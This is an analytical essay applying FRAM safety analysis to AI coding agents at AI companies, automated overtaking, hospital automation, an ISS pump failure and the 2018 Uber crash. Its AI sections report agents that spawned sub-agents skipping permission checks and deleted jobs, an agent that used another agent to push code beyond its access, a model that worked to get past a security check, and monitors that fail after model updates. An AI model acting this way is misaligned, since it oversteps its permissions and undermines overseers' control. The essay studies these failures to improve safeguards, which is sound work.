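These are the reviewers' own impressions, and only 9% of the people invited took part. On the positive side, respondents reported no clear rise in changes that went through without a review they had wanted to do. Among those asked about AI review, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviewing.

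Records from public software projects are harder to interpret. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter in open-source AI research projects. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues had the same trouble with GitHub data in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Agents' changes seemed to get fewer reviews and much faster acceptance, but these trends reversed under other, equally defensible methodological choices. They argue that whether AI helps or harms depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review.

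None of this shows several safeguards weakening together, as the pattern requires. An incident at Anthropic comes closer. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The company was not logging or monitoring that employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

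Logging, monitoring and permission checks were all missing at the same time, as the pattern predicts. But the account does not show that a shared pressure had weakened them, and the gaps may have arisen separately. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

Safeguards can also become stronger, rather than drift, as the volume of code grows. Clinton reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% as Anthropic gained confidence in its AI reviewers, and that its current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is a company describing its own product, and more comments do not necessarily mean better review. Clinton shares some of the researchers' concern and warns that the arrangement degrades if instructions become outdated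 or nobody checks a sample of the AI reviewers' decisions.

### An upgrade that leaves the safeguards behind

Unlike drift, which is slow, an upgrade can change an agent's behaviour overnight. For example, the monitor may have learned to flag the old model's deletion of security checks. If the new model instead leaves each check in place but rewrites the surrounding code so that the check never runs, the unchanged monitor will give scores that are too low. The scores are likely to be furthest off if the company lets staff use a new model before finishing its tests or updating the monitor.

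Two company accounts fit this description. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a new internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed. Earlier models had tended to stop when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new evaluations, built a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it, and then restored limited access. A model designed for much longer tasks is a bigger change than a routine upgrade, so this may be close to the worst case.

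The other account, Clinton's, describes an Anthropic agent that investigated faults. It could read logs, write documents and post messages, but could not change software. After a model upgrade, the agent, without being told to, asked a second agent that could write code to push a fix. A human review step caught this. Clinton concluded that a company should limit what an agent can access and do, rather than rely on the agent's instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do.

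In both cases, the new model made a safeguard outdated, and another safeguard or quick action contained the problem. In FRAM's terms, something downstream damped the variation. These outcomes are encouraging, but companies can report only the cases they notice.

Laboratory work shows that some monitors go out of date. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested monitors that read the numbers inside a model as it runs. They mostly survived quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Further training often made them unreliable, even though the signal they were meant to detect was usually still there. This unreliability showed up only when the monitors were measured again, but the researchers could predict which ones were at risk, and some were easy to repair.

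*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a different monitor, which looks for signs of misalignment during training. Without adjustment, it worked well on one new model, but on another it missed 34.5% of cases with one statistical method and at least 94.5% with two others. Both studies tested narrower tools than the monitors in the FRAM model, which read an agent's whole session. The results make the pattern more plausible but don't show how large the gap would be at an AI company.

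### Agent-written code as the standard for later code

The diagram contains a loop in which the agent writes code, the developer submits it, a reviewer accepts it into the codebase, and the agent reads the codebase before its next task. Each round adds material written by the agent, including tests and documentation.

If the agent habitually leaves out a certain security check, many places in the codebase will eventually lack it. A reviewer who compares a new change with the code around it then sees nothing unusual. Tests won't catch the omission either if the agent wrote them with the same habit. Carlucci and colleagues call this codebase saturation. It requires no lapse by anyone, since good programmers normally follow the existing style.

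Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees had seen agents find a poor pattern in existing code and repeat it. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) describes a slightly different problem, where agents overlook an existing function and write another that does the same job. Someone who later fixes a bug in the original may miss the copy. Reviewers reacted positively or neutrally to these changes, so the copies accumulated without much notice. Here the agent pays too little attention to the codebase, whereas in the FRAM loop it pays too much. In both cases, more of the code that later work builds on comes from the agent.

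The survey gives little further support. Respondents reported no clear change in how often code broke the project's conventions. 32% said they saw the same kinds of mistakes across changes less often than before, while 24% said more often. If agents had strong systematic habits, one would expect repeated mistakes to become more common.

But if saturation had occurred, reviewers would see the agent's habits as normal and would not report them as mistakes, so asking reviewers is a poor test. It would be better to judge new code by a standard the agent could not have influenced, such as tests people wrote before the company started using the agent.

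Anthropic has a loop that works the other way. Clinton says that when an agent discovers a type of bug, the company updates the coding instructions so that later code avoids it. Anthropic also uses several AI reviewers with separate tasks. Clinton says they do not share biases and blind spots, but he reports no test of this. Separate tasks probably help, but reviewers built on one model could still overlook the same things. Carlucci and colleagues raise this concern about using one language model to review another's code.

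### Explanations that anchor the reviewer

An agent usually submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. Suppose the explanation describes a deletion as the removal of a redundant check. The reviewer confirms that the check is gone and the tests pass, then approves the change without asking whether the check was redundant, because the agent has already called it that.

Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of early information to pull later judgements towards it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that it can affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time, who has still read the same explanation. It can also happen without any deception by the agent, which may be wrong about the check and so make the same error in both its code and its explanation.

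Newman and colleagues' results are mixed on whether descriptions anchor reviewers. Descriptions have improved, with 47% of respondents saying that they lacked necessary context less often than before and 20% saying more often. Reviewers therefore have more information that could anchor them, although a good description also helps them find mistakes. Almost half of respondents (49%) said that developers were more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said less often. In those cases, the agent's account may be the only one available. However, 56% said they now put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem, and only 15% disagreed, which suggests that many reviewers do not simply accept the agent's stated purpose.

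Other studies address the question less directly. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers respond differently to different agents, but the agents may also have worked on different kinds of tasks. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that a misleading description could cause AI reviewers to pass code with known vulnerabilities. The finding is relevant because the FRAM model includes an AI reviewer, but it provides little evidence about human reviewers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that studies of public code repositories offer limited insight into how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes.

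This pattern would be the easiest of the four to test. A company could show the same flawed change to two groups of reviewers, give only one group the agent's explanation, and compare how many in each group find the flaw. A survey can't replace this experiment, because people who have been anchored generally don't know it.

### What the other two methods found

Carlucci and colleagues applied two other methods to the same invented company, STPA and Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA). In STPA, analysts model a system as controllers that give instructions and receive feedback, then look for instructions that would be unsafe in some situation. Here, the controllers were the safety staff, the software engineer and the agent. In STECA, analysts look for missing parts in a description of how a system is meant to operate. The researchers wrote this description from the companies' safety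 frameworks and other published documents.

| Method | Question | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | Is the published plan for control complete? | Public documents mention a power to pause or restrict a model but do not name who holds it |
| STPA | Which control actions could be unsafe, and why? | Safety staff stop an agent too late because approval took too long or the warning sat in a queue |
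| FRAM | Could ordinary variation cause harm while the controls work as designed? | Permissions, monitoring and review all relax under the same pressures |

STECA identified about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents cover monitoring and access controls in much more detail than who maintains the rules behind them. They identify someone who can allow the use of a model before its audit is complete, but nobody with equivalent authority to restrict it. People with these responsibilities may exist inside the companies without appearing in public documents.

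Some of the methods' findings complement each other. STECA found no named owner for the rules that the safeguards enforce, and the FRAM pattern of drift describes what might happen to rules that nobody maintains. STPA showed that a delayed warning can make an intervention useless, and the FRAM diagram shows that a delay would matter most at the decision to accept a change.

However, the FRAM and STPA findings overlap more than the researchers' summary suggests. The STPA hazards already included safeguards that do not match the model's capabilities and evaluations influenced by the system being evaluated. The STPA scenarios included reviewers who trust the agent too much, warnings that people come to ignore, and monitors made unreliable by a change in what they observe. FRAM mainly added an account of how these problems could develop together through ordinary work, and of one policy function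 that could affect all of them.

It is hard to tell how much of this STPA would have missed, because the two analyses were not independent. The researchers chose FRAM functions to match the STPA control structure and ran the methods in parallel. They recommend starting with STECA, continuing with STPA and ending with FRAM, but have not tested that order. They also did not rank the findings by likelihood or severity because they lacked the data.

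The methods also need different evidence. Anyone can check for a gap in a published framework by reading the framework, but checking for drift requires records of what a company's safeguards did over many months. The researchers therefore propose that companies regularly disclose some operating figures, at least to an auditor.

### Agents that work around the safeguards

FRAM assumes that variations may combine badly without anyone intending it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would no longer hold if an agent strategically adapted its behaviour to evade the controls, but none of their four patterns requires such an agent.

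The analysis would change considerably if an agent behaved strategically. In the dose example, the important question was how often the variations coincided. But an agent trying to get something past its reviewers could wait until the safeguards were weak, or help to weaken them, so how often the weaknesses coincide on their own would be a poor measure of the danger. The diagram of couplings would still show where the safeguards depend on one another, but an analyst would have to ask how an opponent could exploit those dependencies.

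STPA handles this problem better because an instruction to stop an agent can be late or ineffective whatever the reason. The researchers' STPA scenarios include false feedback and an agent that takes evasive action just before a shutdown, and no FRAM pattern resembles either one.

Some agent behavior falls between honest variation and hostile strategy. OpenAI describes a case in which its long-running model, trying to finish a task, took several steps to get past a security check and stated that purpose in its written reasoning. A FRAM analyst could compare the model with a nurse who works around a missing computer, since both find an unofficial way to get the job done. But the nurse does not study how a check works in order to defeat it. FRAM's principle of approximate adjustment therefore fits the model's motive fairly well but is a poor fit for its method.

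According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), disabling or fooling Anthropic's monitors would be very hard for the models of that time, because the monitors would probably catch the models planning it. That assessment would need repeating after a model upgrade.

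## What has FRAM shown about automated driving, health care and space systems?

In driving, health care and space operations, FRAM has helped researchers describe in detail the work that automation would join or take over. They learned less about the automation itself, which most of them had to imagine, and their recommendations remain largely untested. They got closer to ordinary work than Carlucci and colleagues could with an invented company. Some put drivers in a simulator, some recorded the materials used at patients' bedsides, and others went back to the measurements from a pump that had failed in orbit.

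### Overtaking on a rural road

Grabbe and colleagues built the most developed of these models, to compare how a person and an automated car overtake. They doubted the common argument that because human error causes about 90% of crashes, cars without human drivers would have about 90% fewer. That argument leaves out the accidents that drivers prevent, which nobody records. It also assumes that a machine can replace a person without changing how everyone else on the road behaves.

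In *Safety of automated driving*, Grabbe, Kellnberger and colleagues (2020) argued that existing approval methods could not prove that highly automated cars were safe. They regarded road traffic as complex and tightly coupled, compared the main methods for such systems, and recommended FRAM for the very beginning of development, when a designer can still decide which tasks to automate. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) suggested combining FRAM with STPA. They would start from the whole transport service, including roadside sensors and cloud systems, and only then set requirements for the car.

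The overtaking scenario takes place on a straight, dry road with a limit of 100 km/h. Most overtaking accidents happen in good conditions like these. A driver in a hurry is stuck behind a car doing 80 km/h, with another car behind and a line of traffic approaching in the other lane. The researchers divided the manoeuvre into five stages: following, swerving out, passing, merging and settling back into the lane.

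For work-as-imagined, they used an existing task analysis of driving, based on sources such as the UK Highway Code and observations of drivers. For work-as-done, ten people each drove all four cars in turn in a simulator, thinking aloud and stopping at each stage to explain what they would do next. The finished model covers a stretch of road that takes about a minute to drive. It has 285 functions, 210 of them in the foreground, and 799 couplings. That is more than six times as many functions as in McMillan's model of a hospital's infusions.

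The model is the same whether a person or a machine drives the overtaking car, except for the variability ratings. To rate human drivers, the researchers recorded 30 people in the simulator and tracked their eyes. They could rate actions such as staying in lane this way, but not how well someone had judged a gap. For most functions they relied on interviews in which 30 people estimated how often they did each task early, late or imprecisely.

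The researchers lacked public data on how automated cars perform, so they asked twelve experts, mostly from the German car industry, to rate a Level 4 car, which drives itself under set conditions without a person ready to take over. Nobody observed or simulated the car. For each function, six experts each chose the single most likely timing and precision, and the researchers turned these choices into percentages.

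This procedure makes the comparison hard to trust. Suppose an automated car reacts late one time in ten, and all six experts know it. Each would choose "on time" as the most likely result, so the car in the model would never be late. If three experts instead chose "precise" and three "imprecise", the car in the model would be imprecise half the time, even if every expert thought it behaved the same way on each run. The automation's ratings therefore partly measure how much the experts disagreed. Grabbe and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the human ratings, which is that people have a limited awareness of how well they drive.

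The researchers scored each coupling much as Patriarca and colleagues had for runway incursions, with somewhat different numbers. Timing scores 1 if the output is on time, 2 if early, 4 if late and 5 if it never comes. Precision scores 1, 3 or 5. Suppose a driver corrects the steering on time in 90% of runs and late in 10%, and does so precisely in 20% and acceptably in 80%. The output then scores

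(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3) = 1.3 × 2.6 = 3.38.

The factors for damping and amplifying reduce this to about 2.0. The researchers then multiplied the result by weights for how well connected the two functions are, so that a variation counts for more if it can spread widely, especially to other drivers. They chose the components of these weights by judgement and say that the weights still need empirical validation. Even an output that is always on time and precise scores 0.25 per coupling before weighting, so a function that hardly varies can rank among the riskiest because it has many connections.

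| | Human driver | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with high variability | 5 | 25 |
| Share of functions rated critical | 19% | 26% |
| Functions on the list of main risks | 23 | 22 |
| What those functions involve | Mostly actions, some judgement, no perception | Mostly perception and judgement |
| Prominent example | Keeping a distance from the car ahead | Observing oncoming traffic |

The last example shows what resonance might look like in a car. In the model, the function of observing oncoming traffic receives highly variable information from several other functions, such as judging how much time is left to pass. Its output affects eleven functions, five of which run at the same time, including assessing the gap ahead of the slower car and anticipating that car's course. Most of these five also vary a lot, and all five feed into the decision whether it is safe to overtake. An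 error about the oncoming car could therefore reach that decision by several routes.

When humans drive, the same decision receives a fair amount of variability, but they damp most of it. Their problems start earlier, with keeping their distance from the car ahead. That function has twelve downstream couplings, nine of which lead to the driver behind, who can make the situation worse by reacting sharply or improve it by leaving more room.

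Automation had the higher total score, so Grabbe and colleagues advised against automating the whole manoeuvre. They proposed that the person decide whether to overtake and carry out the pass, while the automation follows the slower car, moves into position and completes the manoeuvre. Person and machine would share about 12% of the functions. If the whole manoeuvre is automated anyway, they suggested testing the automation's main risk functions first, since a car that fails those tests needs no others. This is a sensible way to reject a bad design early, but approving a car on the same tests would be risky because the list of functions comes from the experts' guesses.

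Splitting a manoeuvre that lasts seconds creates handovers, which are new functions with their own variability. The model includes no handovers, so it does not fully support the case for collaboration. Grabbe and colleagues warn that drivers could lose track of the situation or find the division confusing, and they would eventually prefer a system that reassigns tasks as conditions change. They did not build or test either arrangement.

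The researchers compared the model's results for human drivers with accident research. Overtaking despite oncoming traffic is the most common cause of deaths in rural overtaking accidents (42%), and errors in rejoining the lane cause another 14%. The model identified both the decision to overtake and the merge as functions where mistakes are rare but serious. It did not identify the second most common cause, overtaking when the traffic situation is unclear (19%). The comparison is moderately encouraging for the human half of the model, which the researchers tested further in later work. They had no comparable data for the automated half.

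The ratings of automated driving are also out of date. The experts rated the technology of about 2021, when Level 4 cars were still on test drives, and what they expected soon afterwards. *The Contribution of Automated Driving to Road Traffic Safety* (Grabbe, 2024) describes Waymo taxis carrying passengers in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco with no safety driver. A city taxi service doesn't show how well a car overtakes on a country road, but the experts' ratings can't settle how people compare with the automated cars of 2026.

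### Useful variation in a line of cars

In the overtaking model, uneven distances are the human driver's main weakness. In June 2026, Zhou, Jin and colleagues reported in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* that variation in distance can keep traffic flowing. The study did not use FRAM, but it tests a claim FRAM depends on, that ordinary variability is often useful.

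Researchers analysed an experiment in Hefei, China, in which 25 people drove in a line. Traditional theory predicts that, because each driver reacts after a delay, a small change in the leader's speed will grow as it passes back along the line, until the cars at the back are stopping and starting. In the experiment, the disturbances faded and no stop-and-start wave formed.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues simulated a similarly long line of cars using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. They did this with a model calibrated on commercial systems, because no recording of such a line exists. Small changes in the lead car's speed grew into six separate bands of slow traffic. In matched simulations, this growth was associated with fuel use and carbon emissions about 2.7 to 5 times as high.

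The researchers traced the difference to how much room each follower leaves. The gap is roughly

s = s_0 + vT,

where s_0 is the gap when traffic has stopped, v is the speed and T is the time gap to the car ahead. With invented values of 2 metres for s_0 and 1.5 seconds for T, a car leaves 17 metres at 36 km/h and 32 metres at 72 km/h. Data from 22 production systems suggest that cruise control keeps T nearly constant. People vary it, and above a certain speed their largest gaps grow much faster than the formula predicts with a constant T. A driver with room to spare can absorb a slight slowdown without braking hard, so the next driver has less to react to.

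Zhou and colleagues call this mechanism plausible but do not claim to have proved it. They compared real people with simulated machines, and adaptive cruise control is far simpler than a fully automated car. There is also no obvious reason why a machine couldn't consistently leave extra room at higher speeds. The researchers attribute the human advantage to structured adjustment to speed, not to randomness. The result therefore supports Hollnagel's principle that people usefully adjust to conditions, but it gives no reason to expect a benefit from randomness in a language model's answers.

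It also reveals a problem with the scoring in the overtaking model. Under that scoring, a punctual and precise output always damps variability in the next function, so the experts' belief that automation keeps a consistent distance counts in automation's favour. In the simulated line, every car followed its rule consistently, but the disturbance still grew. An analyst who rates each function's consistency without asking how the next car will respond can miss this growth.

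### Infusions, emergency calls and wound dressings

Hospital researchers have used FRAM to study a task before a machine takes part in it. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a project on devices that would manage infusions in intensive care with some independence. The project used FRAM as one of three methods of analysis and, according to the university, focused more on the clinical system than on the technology. The researchers described four ways of using such a device, at different levels of automation, and used them to explore people's views on risk, handovers and how to investigate an accident.

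The project's FRAM paper, by Furniss and colleagues (2020), is about infusions as staff already give them. According to its abstract in IVTeam's *Applying functional resonance analysis method FRAM to intravenous infusion practices*, a team from nursing, medicine, pharmacy, safety, IT and human factors looked at how people in an intensive care unit cope with contradictions, such as conflicting rules and workloads beyond the unit's capacity.

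An autonomous pump would face the same contradictions, and an engineer who had read only the procedures might not know about them, which is a good reason to make the model before designing the pump. But the autonomous pump was hypothetical, so the model can't show whether such a pump would handle these conflicts better than a nurse does, or whether a design based on the analysis would be safer.

AI for emergency calls would be another good subject for FRAM. Call operators miss around a quarter of cardiac arrests that happen outside hospital, and an AI system now exists to help recognise them. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned study of this system with the Welsh Ambulance Service. The study aimed to explore how people involved with the service saw the system's safety and to develop a safety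 case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Neither aim requires a FRAM model, but one could add something, because even a correct alert is of little use if it arrives after the operator has settled on another explanation and stopped asking about breathing.

The study that looked most closely at everyday work was about wound care. In *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, Stabenow, Jurosch and colleagues (2026) examined what a robot would have to do to help a nurse or doctor change a dressing after surgery. They observed 28 dressing changes on one surgical ward in Munich, for patients recovering from gallbladder removal or hernia repair.

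The researchers fitted the dressing trolley with a scanner to record which materials staff used and when. An observer also pressed keys to record what happened. At first the keys recorded how long each person spoke, but this was not useful because carer and patient talked almost constantly. After four rounds of changes, the keys tracked the exchange of materials and information with the assistant, and the observer pressed one each time the carer asked the assistant for something, waited for an item or received one.

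A textbook describes the procedure in eight steps, from preparing the material to disposing of the rubbish. The FRAM model adds the assistant's work, which the researchers grouped into five blocks, such as cleaning the wound or removing a drain. Each item is a resource for the function that uses it. Some functions also have a precondition, since the assistant may have to wait until the wound is visible and someone can tell which dressing it needs.

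Carers rarely made explicit requests of their assistants, and many handovers happened without a word, often after the assistant had stood ready beside the carer for a moment. An experienced assistant who knows the carer is about to clean the wound, for example, brings the swabs and forceps together. Stabenow and colleagues concluded that a robot should likewise prepare items in groups, respond to movement as well as speech, and ask few questions during the procedure.

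They also interviewed a medical student, a senior physician and a hygiene expert, who raised a problem that counting materials would not reveal. The patient is awake and can hear the robot. If it corrects a doctor aloud and the doctor carries on, the patient may start to doubt the doctor. They therefore wanted the robot to phrase its advice as suggestions. The hygiene expert proposed that it go through the necessary items with the staff before anyone approaches the bed.

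These instructions are useful to a designer and would probably be hard to get from the eight steps. However, the robot is only a proposal, and nobody has checked whether one that followed the advice would help. The observations are of human assistants, and carers might well behave differently beside a machine. For instance, they might ask for each item aloud because they don't trust the robot to anticipate what they need.

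The researchers also used only part of FRAM. They counted how often each function was active in each case but did not work out how variations might combine. Suppose a robot opens a sterile dressing early because it expects a routine wound, the wound turns out to need something else, and the carer is too rushed to correct the mistake. The model contains most of what an analyst would need to examine such a case, and doing so before anyone builds the robot would take little effort.

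### A pump failure on the International Space Station

Flight controllers watch the Space Station's telemetry, the measurements it sends to the ground, around the clock. An alarm sounds when a single measurement leaves its permitted range. Experienced controllers can notice trouble sooner by spotting "funny data", their term for an odd combination of values that are each within range. Nobody can list all the odd combinations in advance, since even 30 measurements with only two possible values each can combine in more than a billion ways.

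Iino, Nomoto and colleagues, in *Systemic symptom detection in telemetry of ISS with explainability*, tried to give controllers a machine-learning system that detects such combinations and helps explain them. They built two FRAM models. The first describes how controllers detect and assess problems, to show where the new system would fit. The second, based on interviews with specialists, describes the functions around a cooling pump in the station's Japanese laboratory. More than a hundred measurements relate to that cooling system, and the researchers used the second model to choose which ones to train the software on.

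The software learns to predict what a temperature should be under normal conditions, given the other measurements. It compares its prediction with the actual temperature and raises an alert when the difference is unusually large. The researchers tested it on data from 2012, when the pump failed, using four sets of measurements, all chosen with FRAM.

The set they preferred replaced the first set's five pump measurements with two related to the dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense, and three from another system, abbreviated THC. A different set predicted normal temperatures with less than half the error, but the preferred one gave an earlier warning. This choice fits FRAM's advice to look beyond the part that failed.

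A second program then compared which measurements were within their normal ranges before and after the trouble began. Three were outside their ranges throughout the abnormal period: the temperatures of the cabin, the pump's inverter (part of its electrical supply) and the coolant leaving a heat exchanger. Iino and colleagues inferred that moisture might have condensed on the inverter. They regard their analysis as validated because an astronaut had found a short circuit there during the original investigation.

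The match is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Something other than moisture could have caused the short circuit in the inverter, and the researchers knew about the failure before they began. They also chose the measurements and the alert threshold after testing the options on data from that failure. A fairer test would fix these choices first, then run the software on another failure and count false alarms over long periods without one. The researchers also didn't try measurements chosen without FRAM, so the experiment can't show how much FRAM contributed.

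Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing automation at work, because the software processed real measurements from a real failure. But it did so years after the failure, and no controller had to decide during a shift whether to believe an alert. In *Towards Explainable Anomaly Detection in Safety-critical Systems*, Iino, Nomoto and colleagues (2024) describe the method as verified and validated on the same laboratory's cooling system. They were more cautious in the earlier paper, where they said the method needed further experiments on other systems and more discussion with flight controllers before practical use.

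## How would FRAM be used to investigate an accident and prevent the next?

An investigator using FRAM first models the everyday work, then models the instantiation in which the accident happened, and then compares the accident with similar occasions that went well. Someone who starts with the accident tends to model only what looks wrong in hindsight. For example, a hurried check may look like a serious lapse in an accident report, but it explains less about the accident if most checks are just as hurried.

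The comparison also helps prevent the next accident. If one variation was far outside its usual range, the investigator can look for its cause. If all of them were fairly common, the danger came from their occurring together, and it is usually better to change how the functions are coupled.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Green's *Death By Uber 1* describes this as the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving vehicle. The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives enough detail to work through the crash with FRAM.

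### Everyday work in the test programme

Uber had fitted a Volvo with driving software it was still developing, and the car drove a fixed loop of 11.2 miles. Its sensors included cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software used their readings to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", predict where it would go, and plan the car's speed and course. An operator in the driver's seat watched the road, ready to take over, and recorded unusual events on a tablet. Her supervisors could review video from a camera facing her.

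Uber's cars had driven this loop about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times with the software driving, so there was plenty of ordinary work to study. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and supervisors said they rarely watched the videos.

Two of Uber's decisions had changed this work. Until autumn 2017, a second person sat in the passenger seat and recorded events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet and moved to one operator per car, which let it put more cars on the road. It had also set Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the Volvo's brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

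*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) includes a FRAM analysis of this crash. Seven of its 13 functions did not perform as expected, including reading the crossing sign, classifying obstacles and monitoring the road. Stanton had only the NTSB's short preliminary report and some press coverage, and he did not compare the crash with ordinary trips. His model has no function for supervising operators or for deciding how many people should be in the car. The mapping in the table below, which is neither Stanton's nor the NTSB's, uses the NTSB's final report and adds the company's part.

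| Function | Where its output goes | Ordinary variation | In the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the road | Input to classifying objects | People often cross away from crosswalks | Herzberg crossed where there was no crosswalk |
| Classify objects | Input to predicting paths | An object's label may change | The label changed repeatedly and was never "pedestrian" |
| Predict paths | Input to driving the car | Predictions are worse just after a label changes | The software predicted no collision until 1.2 seconds before impact |
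| Monitor the road | Control for driving the car | The operator's attention comes and goes | She looked down from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact |
| Supervise operators | Control for monitoring the road | Supervisors seldom check the videos | Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers |
| Set up the tests | Resources and controls for the other company functions | Staffing and safeguards change over months | One operator, with Volvo's emergency braking off |

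The model also needs the function "drive the car", which receives the predicted paths and the operator's interventions. Setting up the tests would be a background function in an analysis of a single trip, because it did not change that night. An investigator comparing trips before and after the staffing change has to make it a foreground function.

### The last six seconds

The instantiation begins about six seconds before impact, when the operator looked down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The car was traveling at about 44 mph.

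| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path |
| 5.2 | Other | Predicted that the object would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Switched between these two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still |
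| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Found it partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Found it in the car's path and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Ended the delay, sounded an alarm and began planning a gradual slowdown |

Whenever the label changed, the software treated the object as new and discarded its earlier positions, so it could not detect that the object was moving sideways. It therefore predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was or, if it kept the same label for a moment, that she would move along the lane with the traffic. In FRAM's terms, the coupling between classifying and predicting amplified the variation, because each change of label also erased the evidence of her movement. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away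 from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that the car would brake or swerve violently after falsely detecting a hazard. During the delay, the software checked the hazard without sounding an alarm, though the operator could take over. If the car could still avoid a collision when the delay ended, it would brake as hard as the software allowed. Otherwise, it would sound the alarm and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

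The operator looked up about one second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and begin to respond in time.

### Comparison with occasions that went well

The most useful comparison is with the previous loop that evening. About 23 minutes before the crash, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. That was about five times as long as her glance before the crash, and nothing happened, presumably because nobody was in the way. She looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her inattention was therefore ordinary for that trip, and it became fatal when a five-second glance covered almost exactly the seconds in which she could have prevented the collision.

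About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. That situation was less urgent, but her response suggests that an alarm could get her attention. The alarm before the crash came 0.2 seconds before impact. An alarm at the start of the delay would have come only a second earlier, too late for someone who needs three seconds. An alarm when the software first began repeatedly reclassifying an object on the road might have been early enough, but this approach would also produce more false alarms.

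An investigator would also examine many trips by other operators to find out how often they looked down for five seconds, and whether they did so less when a colleague sat beside them. When someone crossed away from a crosswalk and came to no harm, the investigator would check whether the software had predicted the person's path or the operator had braked. If operators had usually prevented the collision, the software's good record depended on their attention, and removing the second operator was riskier than one would judge from that record.

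Investigators could learn little of this from Uber's records. Uber checked operator videos infrequently and recorded a check only when it revealed an infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones, but without the number of checks, nobody can tell whether that is a high rate.

### Ordinary variation and design defects

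The car's software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical fault that could have contributed to the crash. Even so, it involved more than ordinary variation.

The changing labels were ordinary mistakes, which anyone testing unfinished software should expect because recognising objects is difficult. Discarding an object's earlier positions was a design defect, because it happened whenever the label changed and engineers could correct it. Uber corrected it after the crash. The software also made no provision for people crossing away from crosswalks. This defect is hard to excuse, because Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

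The braking delay is harder to classify. It worked as Uber intended, and the NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in software that still raises false alarms. The delay became dangerous in combination with two other conditions: the software was designed not to brake if braking would only soften an impact, and the single operator might not be looking. The delay could have met a specification that covered only the software.

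The operator's behaviour fits FRAM's theory poorly. Hollnagel's principle of approximate adjustment describes people who cut corners to get their work done, but watching a television show did not help the operator do her job. The NTSB attributed her behaviour to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. Research suggests that the more reliable the automation, the worse people are at noticing its failures. Her behaviour was therefore foreseeable, although that does not make it acceptable. An analyst can represent this effect as a coupling in which each uneventful trip weakens the operator's attention on the next.

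Removing the second operator affected several functions. It made inattention more likely and took away a safeguard against it. The second operator might have seen Herzberg, and their presence would have made it awkward for the other operator to watch television. Working alone, the remaining operator also sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

### The probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

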